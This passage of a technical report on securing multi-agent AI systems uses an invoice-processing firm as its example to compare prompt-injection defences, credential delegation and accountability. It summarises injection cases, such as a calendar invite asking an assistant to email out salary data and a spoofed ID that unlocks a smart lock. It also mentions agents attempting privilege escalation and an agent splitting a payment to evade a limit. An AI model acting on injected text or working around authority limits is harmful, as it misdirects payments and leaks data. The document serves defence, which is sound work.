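When the text reached the hub, attacks succeeded seven to sixteen times as often as when it reached a spoke, and for financial harm the design did no better than an agent with no defence. One reason is that the system judges the spokes against the hub's plan, so a spoke that follows a corrupted plan looks normal. Attacks succeeded at the spokes because the extra models that the hub starts for intermediate steps lacked proper permission checks. These results cover only one system, and the people who tested it were promoting a rival, but the gap is large. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of IsolateGPT, that an untrusted agent can compromise the trusted one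 through the results it returns.

A builder can reduce the danger by keeping free text from outsiders away from the supervisor and by never letting the supervisor's approval alone release a payment.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control can label every agent untrusted, as in the invoice system. The labels are more useful when the enforcement point applies them to individual calls.

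Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. Software records that the assistant may read only that week's calendar for this task. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and software labels the invitation's text untrusted. When the assistant tries to look up the salary, the enforcement point refuses, because personnel records are outside the task and the request came from untrusted text. It refuses the outgoing email on similar grounds. The user can review the refusals and override them. The advantage of this defence over a filter that looks for suspicious wording is that nobody has to recognise the text as malicious.

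However, the enforcement point needs the record of origins. If a check in front of the mail service receives only a valid credential and an outside address, it has to either refuse all outside mail or let this message through.

Kim and colleagues' system keeps such a record. Software gives the trusted agent an identifier in place of a piece of outside data and records the data's source. The trusted agent can ask the agent with few privileges a question about the data, such as the date and place of an event. The software then labels the answer with the sources of everything the less privileged agent had read, because it can't tell which parts that agent used. If the trusted agent puts the answer into a call that the less privileged agent has no permission to make, the system stops and asks the user. This is close to the intersection rule, but the user can grant exceptions.

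In the invoice firm, every payment and every letter to a supplier uses details from an outsider's mail, so all of this work would fall under the exceptions and raise 800 alerts a day. At half a minute each, a clerk would spend six hours and 40 minutes answering them. The system lets a clerk choose to always trust a source, and a tired clerk would probably do so for the invoice mailbox, the source that most needs checking.

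Siu and colleagues point out that checking the source of an instruction requires knowing which inputs acted as instructions for an action and where those inputs came from. Software can keep a fairly good record of where inputs came from. But which ones acted as instructions has to be inferred from what happens inside a neural network, and Siu and colleagues present knowing this as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. Kim and colleagues approximate it by assuming that everything the agent read may have mattered, which is safe but leads to more alerts.

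A system can stop an outsider's text from triggering actions but still let it supply the values those actions use. CaMeL, another design, has one model plan the tool calls from the user's words alone, while a second model processes untrusted text, so the text can't add a call to the plan. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked for their daughter to be given access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. Text from someone else changed the ID, and the wrong person got access. The homeowner had authorised the action, but nothing checked whether the source of the ID was entitled to supply it. The same kind of failure would occur if a payer used an inflated amount from a genuine invoice.

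### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that apply to every program, regardless of what the program's own settings or instructions permit. SEAgent, a framework Ji and colleagues proposed in January 2026, applies this approach to agents in three stages.

Before the system runs, someone labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive it is, how far its results can be trusted and whether they are private. Agents and document stores get simpler labels. During a run, software records in a graph which agents call which tools and message which other agents. Before each tool call, it checks the path leading to that call against a list of rules. One rule blocks any path that starts at an unverified agent and ends at a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie in between. Depending on the rule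 that matches, the software blocks the call, allows it or refers it to the user.

Ji and colleagues used four rules in their main security tests. They added attacks through retrieved documents to InjecAgent, a test set with 80 tools, and no attack succeeded. None succeeded on AgentDojo either, compared with 39.14% against an agent with no defence and 0.82% against IsolateGPT. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people checked.

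Neither test set covers confused deputies between agents. Ji and colleagues had only one such case, the search agent and the smart lock, which SEAgent blocked. The zero is therefore good evidence about text that misleads a single agent, but much weaker evidence about a supervisor and its workers.

It is also unclear how much SEAgent reduces usefulness. On API-Bank, a set of everyday tool tasks, the agent made 72.97% of its tool calls correctly without SEAgent and 68.29% with SEAgent and its memory component. Ji and colleagues call this overall difference modest, but accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools, while results for tasks with one tool or with three or more improved, some slightly and some substantially. When each task was given in a single request and the memory component was switched off, the two-tool score fell only from 79.27% to 71.34%, so the memory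 component may account for much of the loss.

They also ran travel tasks with teams of nine agents and mortgage tasks with teams of five. The share of goals achieved rose from 71.97% to 74.24% on the travel tasks and from 52.46% to 63.11% on the mortgage tasks. But they had switched off the labels and rules in these runs because the tools were simulated, so the results don't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block in a team.

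SEAgent's rules would block the invoice firm's payments. One of the four rules denies any path from an unfiltered outside source to a sensitive tool that writes or executes, and every payment follows such a path from the reader's mail tool to the payer. SEAgent's two false alarms on API-Bank were similar: an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it. The invoice firm could likewise label its mailbox as trusted or write a specific rule that allows the path, but a fraudulent invoice follows the same path as a genuine one. A rule can also test a call's arguments against a text pattern, such as a list of approved web addresses, but it can't look up the order to check whether £4,800 should have been £480.

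SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, so an administrator has to anticipate the dangerous paths. When it prompts the user about a call, the user can choose to allow that pattern permanently, so the control is not fully mandatory.

### Structured data and what remains

The structured handoffs already described for the reader's reports limit the reader's influence over the clerk. The form has no field for an instruction, so the reader can only choose values within an action the clerk already requested, and can't request new actions. This defence suits the invoice firm better than the other two because it doesn't interrupt routine payments. Software can also enforce it without interpreting a model's reasoning.

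A form doesn't work when the task is to follow an outsider's instructions, such as a guide to installing software. In Kim and colleagues' system, the trusted agent can follow such instructions only after the user approves them. The user has to judge whether they are safe, and probably doesn't know enough to do so.

None of the three defences can establish whether an action within everyone's permissions is right. If a registered supplier charges twice for one delivery and an open order matches the second invoice, the request still has a proper origin, follows an allowed path and has the right format in every field. The same is true if the clerk has authority to release payments and uses it dishonestly. Narrower credentials for each assignment and checks on message content would reduce the opportunities for such abuse but not remove them.

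Siu and colleagues' formal definition of a secure action conflicts with one of their own examples. In the example, a cooking assistant orders ingredients and charges a particular card because text on a recipe website named it. They count this as a violation because only the user may choose the card, even though the purchase serves the user's task. But their definition allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so the purchase counts as secure. Invoices raise the same problem, because the supplier is supposed to influence the payment and the firm has to decide how much influence to allow in each field.

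A series of permitted actions can also have a result that nobody permitted. Suppose a supplier queries a dozen invoices over several months and the correspondent answers each query correctly. Together, the answers might reveal how the firm sets its prices, even though no single answer does. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism on whether they limit the total an agent can learn or disclose. Two families, data-origin tracking and signed records of an action's history, partially helped, and the other eight did not help.

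## Passing authority from supervisor to worker

When the invoice firm's supervisor tells the payer to release £1,200, the enforcement point in front of the bank needs proof that the payer is allowed to make the payment. The payer's harness sends a credential with the call, usually a token, which is a short piece of signed data. The token could allow the payer to make only this payment, any payment up to £5,000, or any change the clerk could make in the firm's systems.

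### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest method is to give the worker the user's own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth, the protocol that lets an application use someone's account without their password. It calls this method impersonation, because the service that receives the token can't tell the worker from the user. Under delegation, the worker keeps its own identity, and its token names both the worker and the user it represents.

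The invoice firm's clerk can update the register of suppliers' bank details, but the payer can't. With the clerk's token, the payer could change a supplier's account number and then pay into the new account, which is the combination the permission table was meant to prevent. The log would record both actions as the clerk's.

Impersonation can be narrower than this. Jones and colleagues allow limits on its scope and duration, or a token that works only once. A payer agent with a one-minute token for one payment in the clerk's name could do little damage, but the clerk would still be logged as the one who released the payment. Red Hat, a software company that has built a demonstration of delegation between agents, notes that the problem grows when agents call other agents, because the whole chain then appears as one person.

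Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse, Meta's shopping agent, is partly about passing authority to an agent. According to *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, Amazon blocked Muse from buying on its site and complained that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent and appears to store customers' login details. Meta replied that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. That makes it harder for the model to leak a password, but Amazon still can't tell whether a person or an agent placed an order.

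Naming everyone in the chain reduces privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that services could use such records to link a person's activities and goals across sites. She also points out that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. The invoice firm could therefore send the bank a code instead of the clerk's name and keep the key that links the two.

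### Four limits on one payment

Under delegation, the payer's effective authority is what remains after four limits apply at once:

effective authority = U ∩ R ∩ T ∩ C

U is what the user may do, R is what the worker's role allows, T is what this task needs, and C is what current conditions permit.

Suppose invoice 527 is for £1,200 against order 2041. The clerk may pay registered suppliers up to £10,000 and update the register. The payer's role allows payments up to £5,000. The task is to pay £1,200 for this invoice, on the conditions that the order is open and the invoice is unpaid.

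| Attempted call | U: clerk | R: payer's role | T: task | C: conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier £1,200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay the supplier £1,200 again | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay the supplier £4,800 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Pay the supplier £7,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |

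Simpler systems use only the first two limits. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user called Bob may read finance and administration documents, and an agent may read finance and engineering documents. Bob can open three of five test documents himself but only two through the agent. An agent with access to every department still can't show Bob the personnel files, because Bob has no right to them. But those two limits don't depend on what Bob asked for, so an agent summarising one finance report could read all the others. At the invoice firm, the same two limits would allow the £4,800 payment.

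The task limit is the hardest to write down. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization envelope for a record that states which operations, objects and recipients a task covers, for how long, and how many times agents may pass it on. People rarely give instructions in this form. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose, and the model has to infer which actions a request to "triage these tickets" includes.

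*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system at Microsoft that comes close to the full rule. Every call by an agent carries a "compound identity" made up of the user's token, the agent's own identity and the context, such as the incident the agent is working on. Software computes the intersection of the permissions attached to each. The system can restrict an agent to certain tools, certain functions of a tool and certain values, or let it act only during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

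Malik and colleagues report that over eight months no unauthorised write occurred, and the system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts that it detected. The first result is due in large part to a decision not to let agents write to the core platform or network devices. Agents instead passed such changes to fixed scripts that people had reviewed. Both figures come from the system's developers and would not include undetected attempts.

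### Narrowing authority at each handoff

Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow authority and never widen it. If P(k) is the authority of the party at position k in the chain, then:

P(k+1) ⊆ P(k)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. For the £1,200 payment, the chain might look like this:

| k | Holder | Authority P(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clerk | Pay registered suppliers up to £10,000 each, update the register |
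| 1 | Supervisor | Pass on payments for today's 400 invoices, up to £5,000 each |
| 2 | Payer | Pay £1,200 once for invoice 527, within five minutes |

In the middle row, the supervisor has no payment tool, but its authority must still cover payments, or the rule would leave it no payment authority to pass to the payer. The builder therefore has to separate the right to delegate payments from the right to make them. The supervisor's token covers payments, but the enforcement point refuses a payment call from the supervisor because its role doesn't include making them. Red Hat's design lacks this distinction and intersects the permissions of every agent in the chain, so the firm couldn't make payments unless it listed them among the supervisor's own capabilities.

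The rule also permits a supervisor to pass on all of its authority, since a set is a subset of itself, and it does not ensure that a narrower authority is the right one. A misled supervisor could request a token for £4,800, which is within its authority for the day. To prevent this, the software that issues the payer's token should check the matcher's draft entry against the order, then take the amount from that entry and not from the supervisor's request.

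A limit on total payments needs a separate check. Suppose the clerk limits the day's payments to £600,000. Each of 400 tokens for £5,000 fits within that limit, but together they allow £2 million. The issuing software has to track how much of the limit remains, subtracting the amount of each token it issues.

### The life of one credential

A token for the £1,200 payment could go through six steps:

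1. **Grant.** The clerk logs in and starts the day's run. An authorization server, the software that issues tokens, records what the clerk has allowed.
2. **Identification.** The supervisor's and payer's harnesses each prove to the server which program they are. This alone gives neither any right to act.
3. **Narrowing.** Once the matcher has drafted the ledger entry, the supervisor requests a token for the payer. The server checks that the supervisor may pass payments to the payer, applies the limits and issues a token for this payment alone.
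4. **Binding.** The server ties the token to a cryptographic key that only the payer's harness holds.
5. **Checking.** The harness sends the token with the payment call and signs the call with its key. The enforcement point checks the token, the key, the payment details and the present conditions.
6. **Expiry.** The token stops working after one payment or five minutes, whichever comes first.

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's list of what a grant should record. The list includes the principal, the person granting the authority, the party that will act, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity and whether the authority may be delegated further. Without the last item, the server can't check whether the payer may delegate to another worker.

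Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares an ordinary bearer token to cash, because whoever has it can often use it. Binding the token to a key makes it less useful to a thief, who would also need the key. Binding doesn't help if text misleads the payer itself, since the payer's harness will sign the harmful call with the right key.

The token and the key should stay in the harness, where the model can't read them or copy them into a message. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), which proposes combining existing mechanisms, also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents. In Red Hat's demonstration, the agents carry no tokens and the surrounding infrastructure makes every access decision. This also lets operators run the same agent twice with different permissions by changing only the policy.

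An enforcement point works only if every route to the tool passes through it. If the payer's machine also stores the bank's permanent access key in a settings file, a program could use it to call the bank directly and skip the check. In an August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, the US standards institute NIST warned about long-lived keys left unencrypted in settings files and logs, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT.

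In Malik and colleagues' system, the enforcement point first validates the user's token and the agent's identity, then checks access to the platform, the tool, the function and the values in the call, and finally checks the context. A failure at any stage stops the call. Most refusals came at the check on values, so permission to use a function would often have been too broad by itself. The agents also regularly tried to call tools that weren't on their list, because the models had hallucinated capabilities.

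The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so checking the invoice system's 4,800 daily calls would take about 15 seconds. Mistaken refusals would take more time. Malik and colleagues report a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 14 legitimate calls a day that someone has to look into.

### What existing standards provide

Three established mechanisms each cover part of this process.

| Mechanism | What it contributes | What it lacks |
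|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Trades one token for another that can name the user and the current worker | Doesn't require the new token to be narrower |
| Macaroons | Let a holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove | Don't by themselves prove which worker is calling |
| Workload identity | Proves which running program is calling | Doesn't show who asked for the action or why |

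In token exchange, the supervisor's harness sends the authorization server a token that represents the clerk, and usually another that represents the worker. The harness can also state which service the new token is for and what that token should permit. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

A token can list the earlier agents in the chain as a history. Under the standard, a service must ignore them when it decides on access and consider only the user, the current worker and the token's own limits. If the supervisor had only £5,000 of authority to pass on, the supervisor's name in the token wouldn't show this to the bank's enforcement point. The authorization server must therefore apply every earlier limit before it issues the payer's token.

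Red Hat's demonstration cites the standard as its model but departs from it here. It puts the agent in the field meant for the user and lists the user among the agents. In its two-agent example, a service that followed the standard would treat the user, Alice, as part of the history and ignore her permissions. An auditor should therefore check both what a token contains and how the receiving service reads it.

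Macaroons make narrowing part of the token itself. To add a restriction such as "at most £1,200", the supervisor's harness computes:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

HMAC is a function that combines a secret and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The payer receives only the restrictions and the new signature. To delete "at most £1,200" undetected, it would need the old signature, which it never had. The enforcement point knows the original secret, so it can repeat the calculation and detect the change. Surapani and colleagues caution that the software checking a restriction must be able to interpret it. A limit to order 2041 is no use if the enforcement point can't look up the order.

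Workload identity identifies a running program, as a staff badge identifies a person. SPIFFE, a common version, issues a cryptographic identity and replaces its keys automatically. Sweeney points out that an administrator has to set it up first, and OAuth also expects applications to register beforehand. Advance setup suits five permanent agents better than a supervisor that starts new workers on demand.

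According to Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, ordinary OAuth tokens can't be narrowed without going back to the server. Macaroons can, but in March 2026 no major identity provider, including Kolhe's employer, Okta, supported them natively. Going back to the server is hardly a drawback for the invoice firm, since its agents all work in one place and the server can check the amount against the order. Narrowing without a server is more useful when workers run in other organisations or lose their connection.

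### The state of the standards

By December 2026, no proposal written specifically for delegation between agents had become a finished standard. The most advanced effort is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Its workload identity working group, WIMSE, adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and by September had replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. The July version applies existing standards to agents and identifies gaps but defines no new protocol.

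Several individual drafts try to close the gap in token exchange. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a token's history shows who acted but not which limits applied at each handoff, and that the delegating agent never confirms it cryptographically. The draft proposes a new field to address this. Niyikiza, of the company Tenuo, has submitted a draft to the IETF for tokens whose permissions a holder can narrow without contacting a server, including by limiting a tool's arguments. *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) has the same aim for chains of two or more handoffs. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so none of these has the IETF's endorsement.

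The basic questions are also still open. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. The IETF declined in July, but the session later took place at its San Francisco meeting. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed at the same meeting whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If the firm runs three copies of the payer, the answer determines whether a token for one works for the other two.

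NIST received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to start again. A firm building now can reasonably use OAuth and workload identity, but should keep its own rules for narrowing authority in a separate component that it can replace later.

### Comparing frameworks and testing a broker

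*Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026) applies a strict test. A system passes only if an attacker who controls all of a model's output still can't exceed the authority delegated to that model. The paper considers four threats: an agent misusing its legitimate authority for an outsider, a thief reusing a stolen token, injected text leading an agent to gain extra permissions, and a compromised worker with more access than its task requires.

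The paper derives eight requirements from these threats and checks four widely used products against them. Three of the products, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, are frameworks for building agents. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper rates MCP twice, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside other standards.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP, rated with the frameworks | MCP, rated with the standards |
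|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a human grant | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Credential works for one worker only | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Credentials are short-lived | Absent | Yes | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cancelled authority stops working promptly | Absent | Partial | Absent |
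| Complete log that resists tampering | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Decisions made outside the model | Absent | Partial | Partial |

The two MCP ratings differ on three of the eight requirements, so those cells are unreliable. In both ratings, MCP doesn't narrow authority between agents. It does tie each token to one server, so a token stolen from a mail server wouldn't work at a payment server. The paper's table of threats lists this as partial protection against token theft. Every other entry in the table, across all four products, is rated vulnerable by default.

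The ratings describe only built-in features. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add one. The evidence also varies by product. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its July 2026 specification. A separate audit cited in the paper partly corroborates the LangGraph result. It found that LangGraph doesn't recheck each call's actual arguments by default.

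A specification also can't show what people deploy. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. An auditor therefore has to examine the servers a system connects to, whichever version of MCP they use.

The second half of the paper tests a broker, a small program that issues narrowed tokens and enforces their limits on every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios, each with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised worker that shared the main credential could take all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could take exactly the actions its task allowed, an average of 1.5. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

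These results are largely true by design, since a program that permits only the delegated actions puts all others out of reach, and a worker with everyone's credential can do everything. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio of 5,400 to one depends on how many actions they put in the simulation. They emphasise that a worker's reach stays the same as the system grows, which is the more useful finding. An invoice firm could add 50 tools without increasing what a compromised payer can do.

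The simulation also counts actions without weighting them by harm, so a wrong payment counts the same as a wrong calendar lookup. The broker would not stop a fraudulent £1,200 payment if the payer held a valid token for it.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They tested it in an artificial environment with no live model and didn't connect it to any of the frameworks. One test found that a stolen token works if the thief can pass as the worker it belongs to, so binding a token to a worker is only as secure as the system that establishes workers' identities. The decision itself took about 0.0026 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds at Microsoft, but the broker ran on a laptop and checked simple pairs of tools and resources.

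### When permissions change during a task

Suppose the payer receives its £1,200 token at 2pm, and at 2:02 the finance director lowers the payer's ceiling to £1,000. If the enforcement point checks only the token, the payment can still go through until 2:05. If it also looks up the payer's current role, it refuses the payment. The token should therefore carry the task's limits, and the enforcement point should look up the role and conditions at every call. Malik and colleagues report that a rule change at Microsoft takes effect in under 30 seconds.

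When a fresh lookup is impossible, an old rule still applies until the token expires. A five-minute token for one payment limits the firm's risk to £1,200, while a token that lasts all day could let the payer keep making payments under the old ceiling until the evening.

Cancelling the supervisor's token may not cancel the payer's token. Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and Jones and colleagues leave it to each system to pass cancellations on. When a token is cancelled, the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* also cancels every token derived from it. A firm that relies on cancellations being passed on should test this in a drill.

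A refusal halfway through also leaves work unfinished. In the example, the ledger has a draft entry with no payment. An agent that learns the new ceiling might try to finish the job by splitting the payment into £1,000 and £200. The task limit prevents this, because the token allows only a single payment of exactly £1,200. After the refusal, the software should mark the invoice as unpaid and send it to the clerk.

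A worker sometimes needs more authority than it was first given. If the supplier correctly points out that delivery brings the total to £1,350, neither the payer nor the supervisor should be able to raise the limit on the existing token. The supervisor has to request a new one, and the server checks the new amount against the order and the clerk's original grant. If the grant doesn't cover the new amount, the clerk decides whether to approve it.

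Access can also widen without anyone changing a permission. If the company behind the correspondent's mail tool adds a function for sharing files, the correspondent can do something nobody reviewed. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend fresh approval whenever a tool is added or its description changes. They also list a changed model or prompt as a reason to cancel an agent's credentials, since the changed agent may not behave like the one that was approved.

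### Standing access and access when needed

Under standing access, a worker holds a permission all the time. This is simple, and the worker can carry on if the authorization server fails, but the payer could also make payments at 3am on a Sunday, when the firm has no invoices to process. Under just-in-time access, the server grants a permission when the worker needs it and withdraws it afterwards, so for most of the week the payer has no payment token to misuse.

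The worker still needs some credential to request others. Surapani and colleagues use a permanent credential only to identify the program making the request. The server grants authority to act separately, after it has evaluated the user, the rules and the requested call. If the permanent credential also authorized payments, the worker would again have standing access.

Just-in-time access needs to be much shorter for agents than for people. Microsoft's system grants elevated access for up to eight hours, which suits an engineer repairing a network, but the invoice system could make all of its 4,800 calls in that time. Malik and colleagues avoid this by giving elevated access only to the reviewed scripts and by requiring several people to approve production writes, through a process that agents can't start.

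When a firm can't tell in advance which records a task will require, it can set outer limits on access. For example, if a supplier disputes a price, the matcher might need the contract, a delivery note or last year's orders, depending on what it finds. The clerk might let the matcher read, but not change, any record about this supplier from the past 12 months. Software can then grant each request within those limits and refer the rest to the clerk. According to @IT, NIST describes a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance.

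The software shouldn't rely on the worker's explanation of why it needs more access, because misleading text may have shaped that explanation too. It can check facts instead, such as whether the supplier has an open dispute. It should also ask people to approve few requests because, according to @IT, NIST warns that people who face constant requests may approve them by reflex.

Microsoft's compound identity requires the user to have an active session, and Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request without a user behind it, so if the clerk goes home at 5pm with 60 invoices left, the agents have to stop. OAuth can provide a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new tokens while the user is away, but that is close to standing access. The firm could instead have the clerk approve those 60 invoices before leaving, specifying a total amount and an expiry time of midnight.

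For routine work, the firm could combine both approaches. The reader can keep its permission to open the invoice mailbox, since opening mail has little effect by itself and happens all day. The payer and the correspondent should get a separate token for each payment or letter. This makes the authorization server the most sensitive part of the system, because anyone who can make it issue tokens can authorize a payment. The agents should have no access to its rules or signing keys.

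## Deciding who answers for what a worker does

A valid token proves that the payer had authority to release a payment, but it doesn't settle who must recover the money if the payment was a mistake, or who must explain the mistake to the finance director. The firm should decide both in advance, because after a loss everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

### Four questions behind "who is responsible?"

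Suppose £4,800 is paid on a £480 invoice because the reader misplaced a digit. "Who is responsible?" could then mean any of four questions.

| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The reader reported the wrong amount and the payer released it |
| Who authorised the action? | The clerk who started the day's run, though not for that sum |
| Who should have checked it? | Whoever is in charge of comparing payments with orders |
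| Who must explain and repair the harm? | The payer's owner recovers the money, and the reader's owner explains the misreading |

Different people handle the repair and the explanation here because the payer's owner can call the bank at once, while finding the cause may take days.

Reid and colleagues treat the first two questions as the two halves of attribution, which they call causal attribution and principal attribution. Causal attribution depends on the trace, which shows what each agent did, while principal attribution depends on the login and permission records, which show on whose behalf the agent did it. A firm can therefore know which copy of the payer sent the money without knowing which clerk's run it belonged to.

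Causal attribution can fail because part of the record is missing, or because the decisive step is hard to identify in a complete record. Reid and colleagues regard both as record-keeping problems. Attribution can also fail because no step was decisive and the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and they think an investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

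A trace can't show who should have checked the payment or who has to repair the harm, because that depends on what the firm decided beforehand. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly argue that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisational research for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without questioning. A current model's zone is wide, since it complies with nearly anything its safety training and instructions don't rule out. In a long chain, each agent can then pass along a slightly wrong request as "an unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them. That would catch some errors, but the firm would still have to name the person accountable for what the agents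 do.

### How a firm loses track of the principal

Reid and colleagues describe three gaps that can leave investigators with an agent at fault and nobody behind it.

The most familiar problem is a shared credential. If all the invoice workers log in to the firm's systems as "invoice-service", the ledger and the bank record the same name for all of them. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose author is promoting his own delegation protocol, notes that when three agents share an account, every action looks the same in the logs. Similarly, if the payer uses a clerk's login, the records don't distinguish its actions from the clerk's. NIST's *Back to the Future* singles out financial transactions as a case where this matters, because a firm may need to prove who made a transaction even if that person later denies it.

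The principal can also go unrecorded when one agent serves several people. Suppose one clerk has the supervisor process the day's invoices while another has it settle a disputed bill. If the log records only that the supervisor assigned a payment, the auditor can't tell which clerk's request led to it. The software has to store the clerk's identity with each task, and the payer's credential should include it too.

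In the remaining case, the agent has its own identity but no linked owner. The register might list the matcher under a contractor who left in the spring, or under a team mailbox that six people read. Before an owner leaves, the firm needs to transfer all of that person's agents to someone else.

Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already provide the technology to close all three gaps. NIST likewise describes them as old problems that have returned because firms are putting features and quick results ahead of security.

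### Filling the roles

Each running copy of a worker needs its own identity. Suppose the firm runs three copies of the payer, and someone started one with last month's instructions. If the log lists all three as "payer", a reader can't tell that copy's actions from the others'. Reid and colleagues ask for identifiers for individual copies, not only for types of agent or models.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, explain that this is harder than issuing staff numbers because software can copy and retire agents within seconds, and thousands of them may be structurally identical. They propose an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a link to an accountable human. Their design is for open networks without a trusted registrar, whereas the invoice firm can issue the numbers itself. They also criticise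 SPIFFE, the common workload identity standard, for proving which program is running but not which model is running inside it. That criticism applies to the firm too, so it should record the model version, the instructions and the tool list next to each copy's number.

Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST has asked industry whether such identities should be permanent or tied to a task. The invoice firm can use both by giving each copy of the worker a new number in each run and keeping a permanent entry for the worker's role, with the owner's name.

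A worker's owner needs the power to change its instructions, take away its tools and halt it. Someone without those powers can be blamed for what the worker does but can't correct or stop it.

Every permission also needs an approver, and the register should record who granted it, why, and until when. In an example from O'Reilly's article, a finance assistant with access to a customer database asks a second agent to summarise some transactions, and the second agent ends up working on customer records that nobody gave it permission to use. The article calls this a ghost permission. An auditor would find this access in the logs but no approver for it in the register. The approver should not be the worker's owner, who wants the work done and will tend to favour more access.

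Each monitoring point needs an owner as well, because a broken check is easy to miss. If the software that compares payments with orders stops running, its alerts stop too, and there appear to be unusually few problems. This owner confirms that the check is running, reads its results and answers for what it misses. The owner should again be someone other than the owner of the worker under review.

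Finally, the firm needs a rule for harm that no single step caused. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles assigned in advance, so it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. At the invoice firm, the owner of the worker whose action reached the outside world starts the repair. If the investigation finds no step at fault within five working days, the owner of the whole run must explain the harm and change the process.

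### The responsibility table and a test case

The table uses job titles, but the firm's own copy should name a person and a deputy for each one, since a post can be vacant when a payment goes wrong.

| Agent | Owner | Approver of its permissions | Owner of the check on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Accounts manager | Finance director | Internal auditor |
| Reader | Accounts manager | IT manager | Purchasing manager |
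| Matcher | Purchasing manager | Finance director | Internal auditor |
| Payer | Treasurer | Finance director | Accounts manager |
| Correspondent | Supplier relations manager | IT manager | Internal auditor |
| The run as a whole | Accounts manager | Finance director | Internal auditor |

A payment that broke no rule is a good test of the table. Suppose order 2077 is for two deliveries at £3,600 each. The first delivery arrives, and the supplier sends an invoice without an order number. The supervisor's instructions for such an invoice are to have the matcher look for the order and the correspondent ask the supplier for a corrected copy. The matcher finds order 2077, and the payer correctly releases £3,600.

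The next day, the corrected copy arrives with a new invoice number. The reader reports it accurately. The matcher finds £3,600 still open on order 2077, meant for the second delivery, and drafts an entry. Because the payer's token is valid, the invoice number is unpaid and the amount matches the draft, the payer sends another £3,600 for goods that haven't arrived.

The trace identifies the copy of the payer that released the money, but that copy and every other agent did what they should have done. The clerk who started the second day's run authorised the payment without knowing about the first invoice. The accounts manager owns the check on payments, which compares amounts with orders and worked as designed. The firm had no check on deliveries, so nobody owned one.

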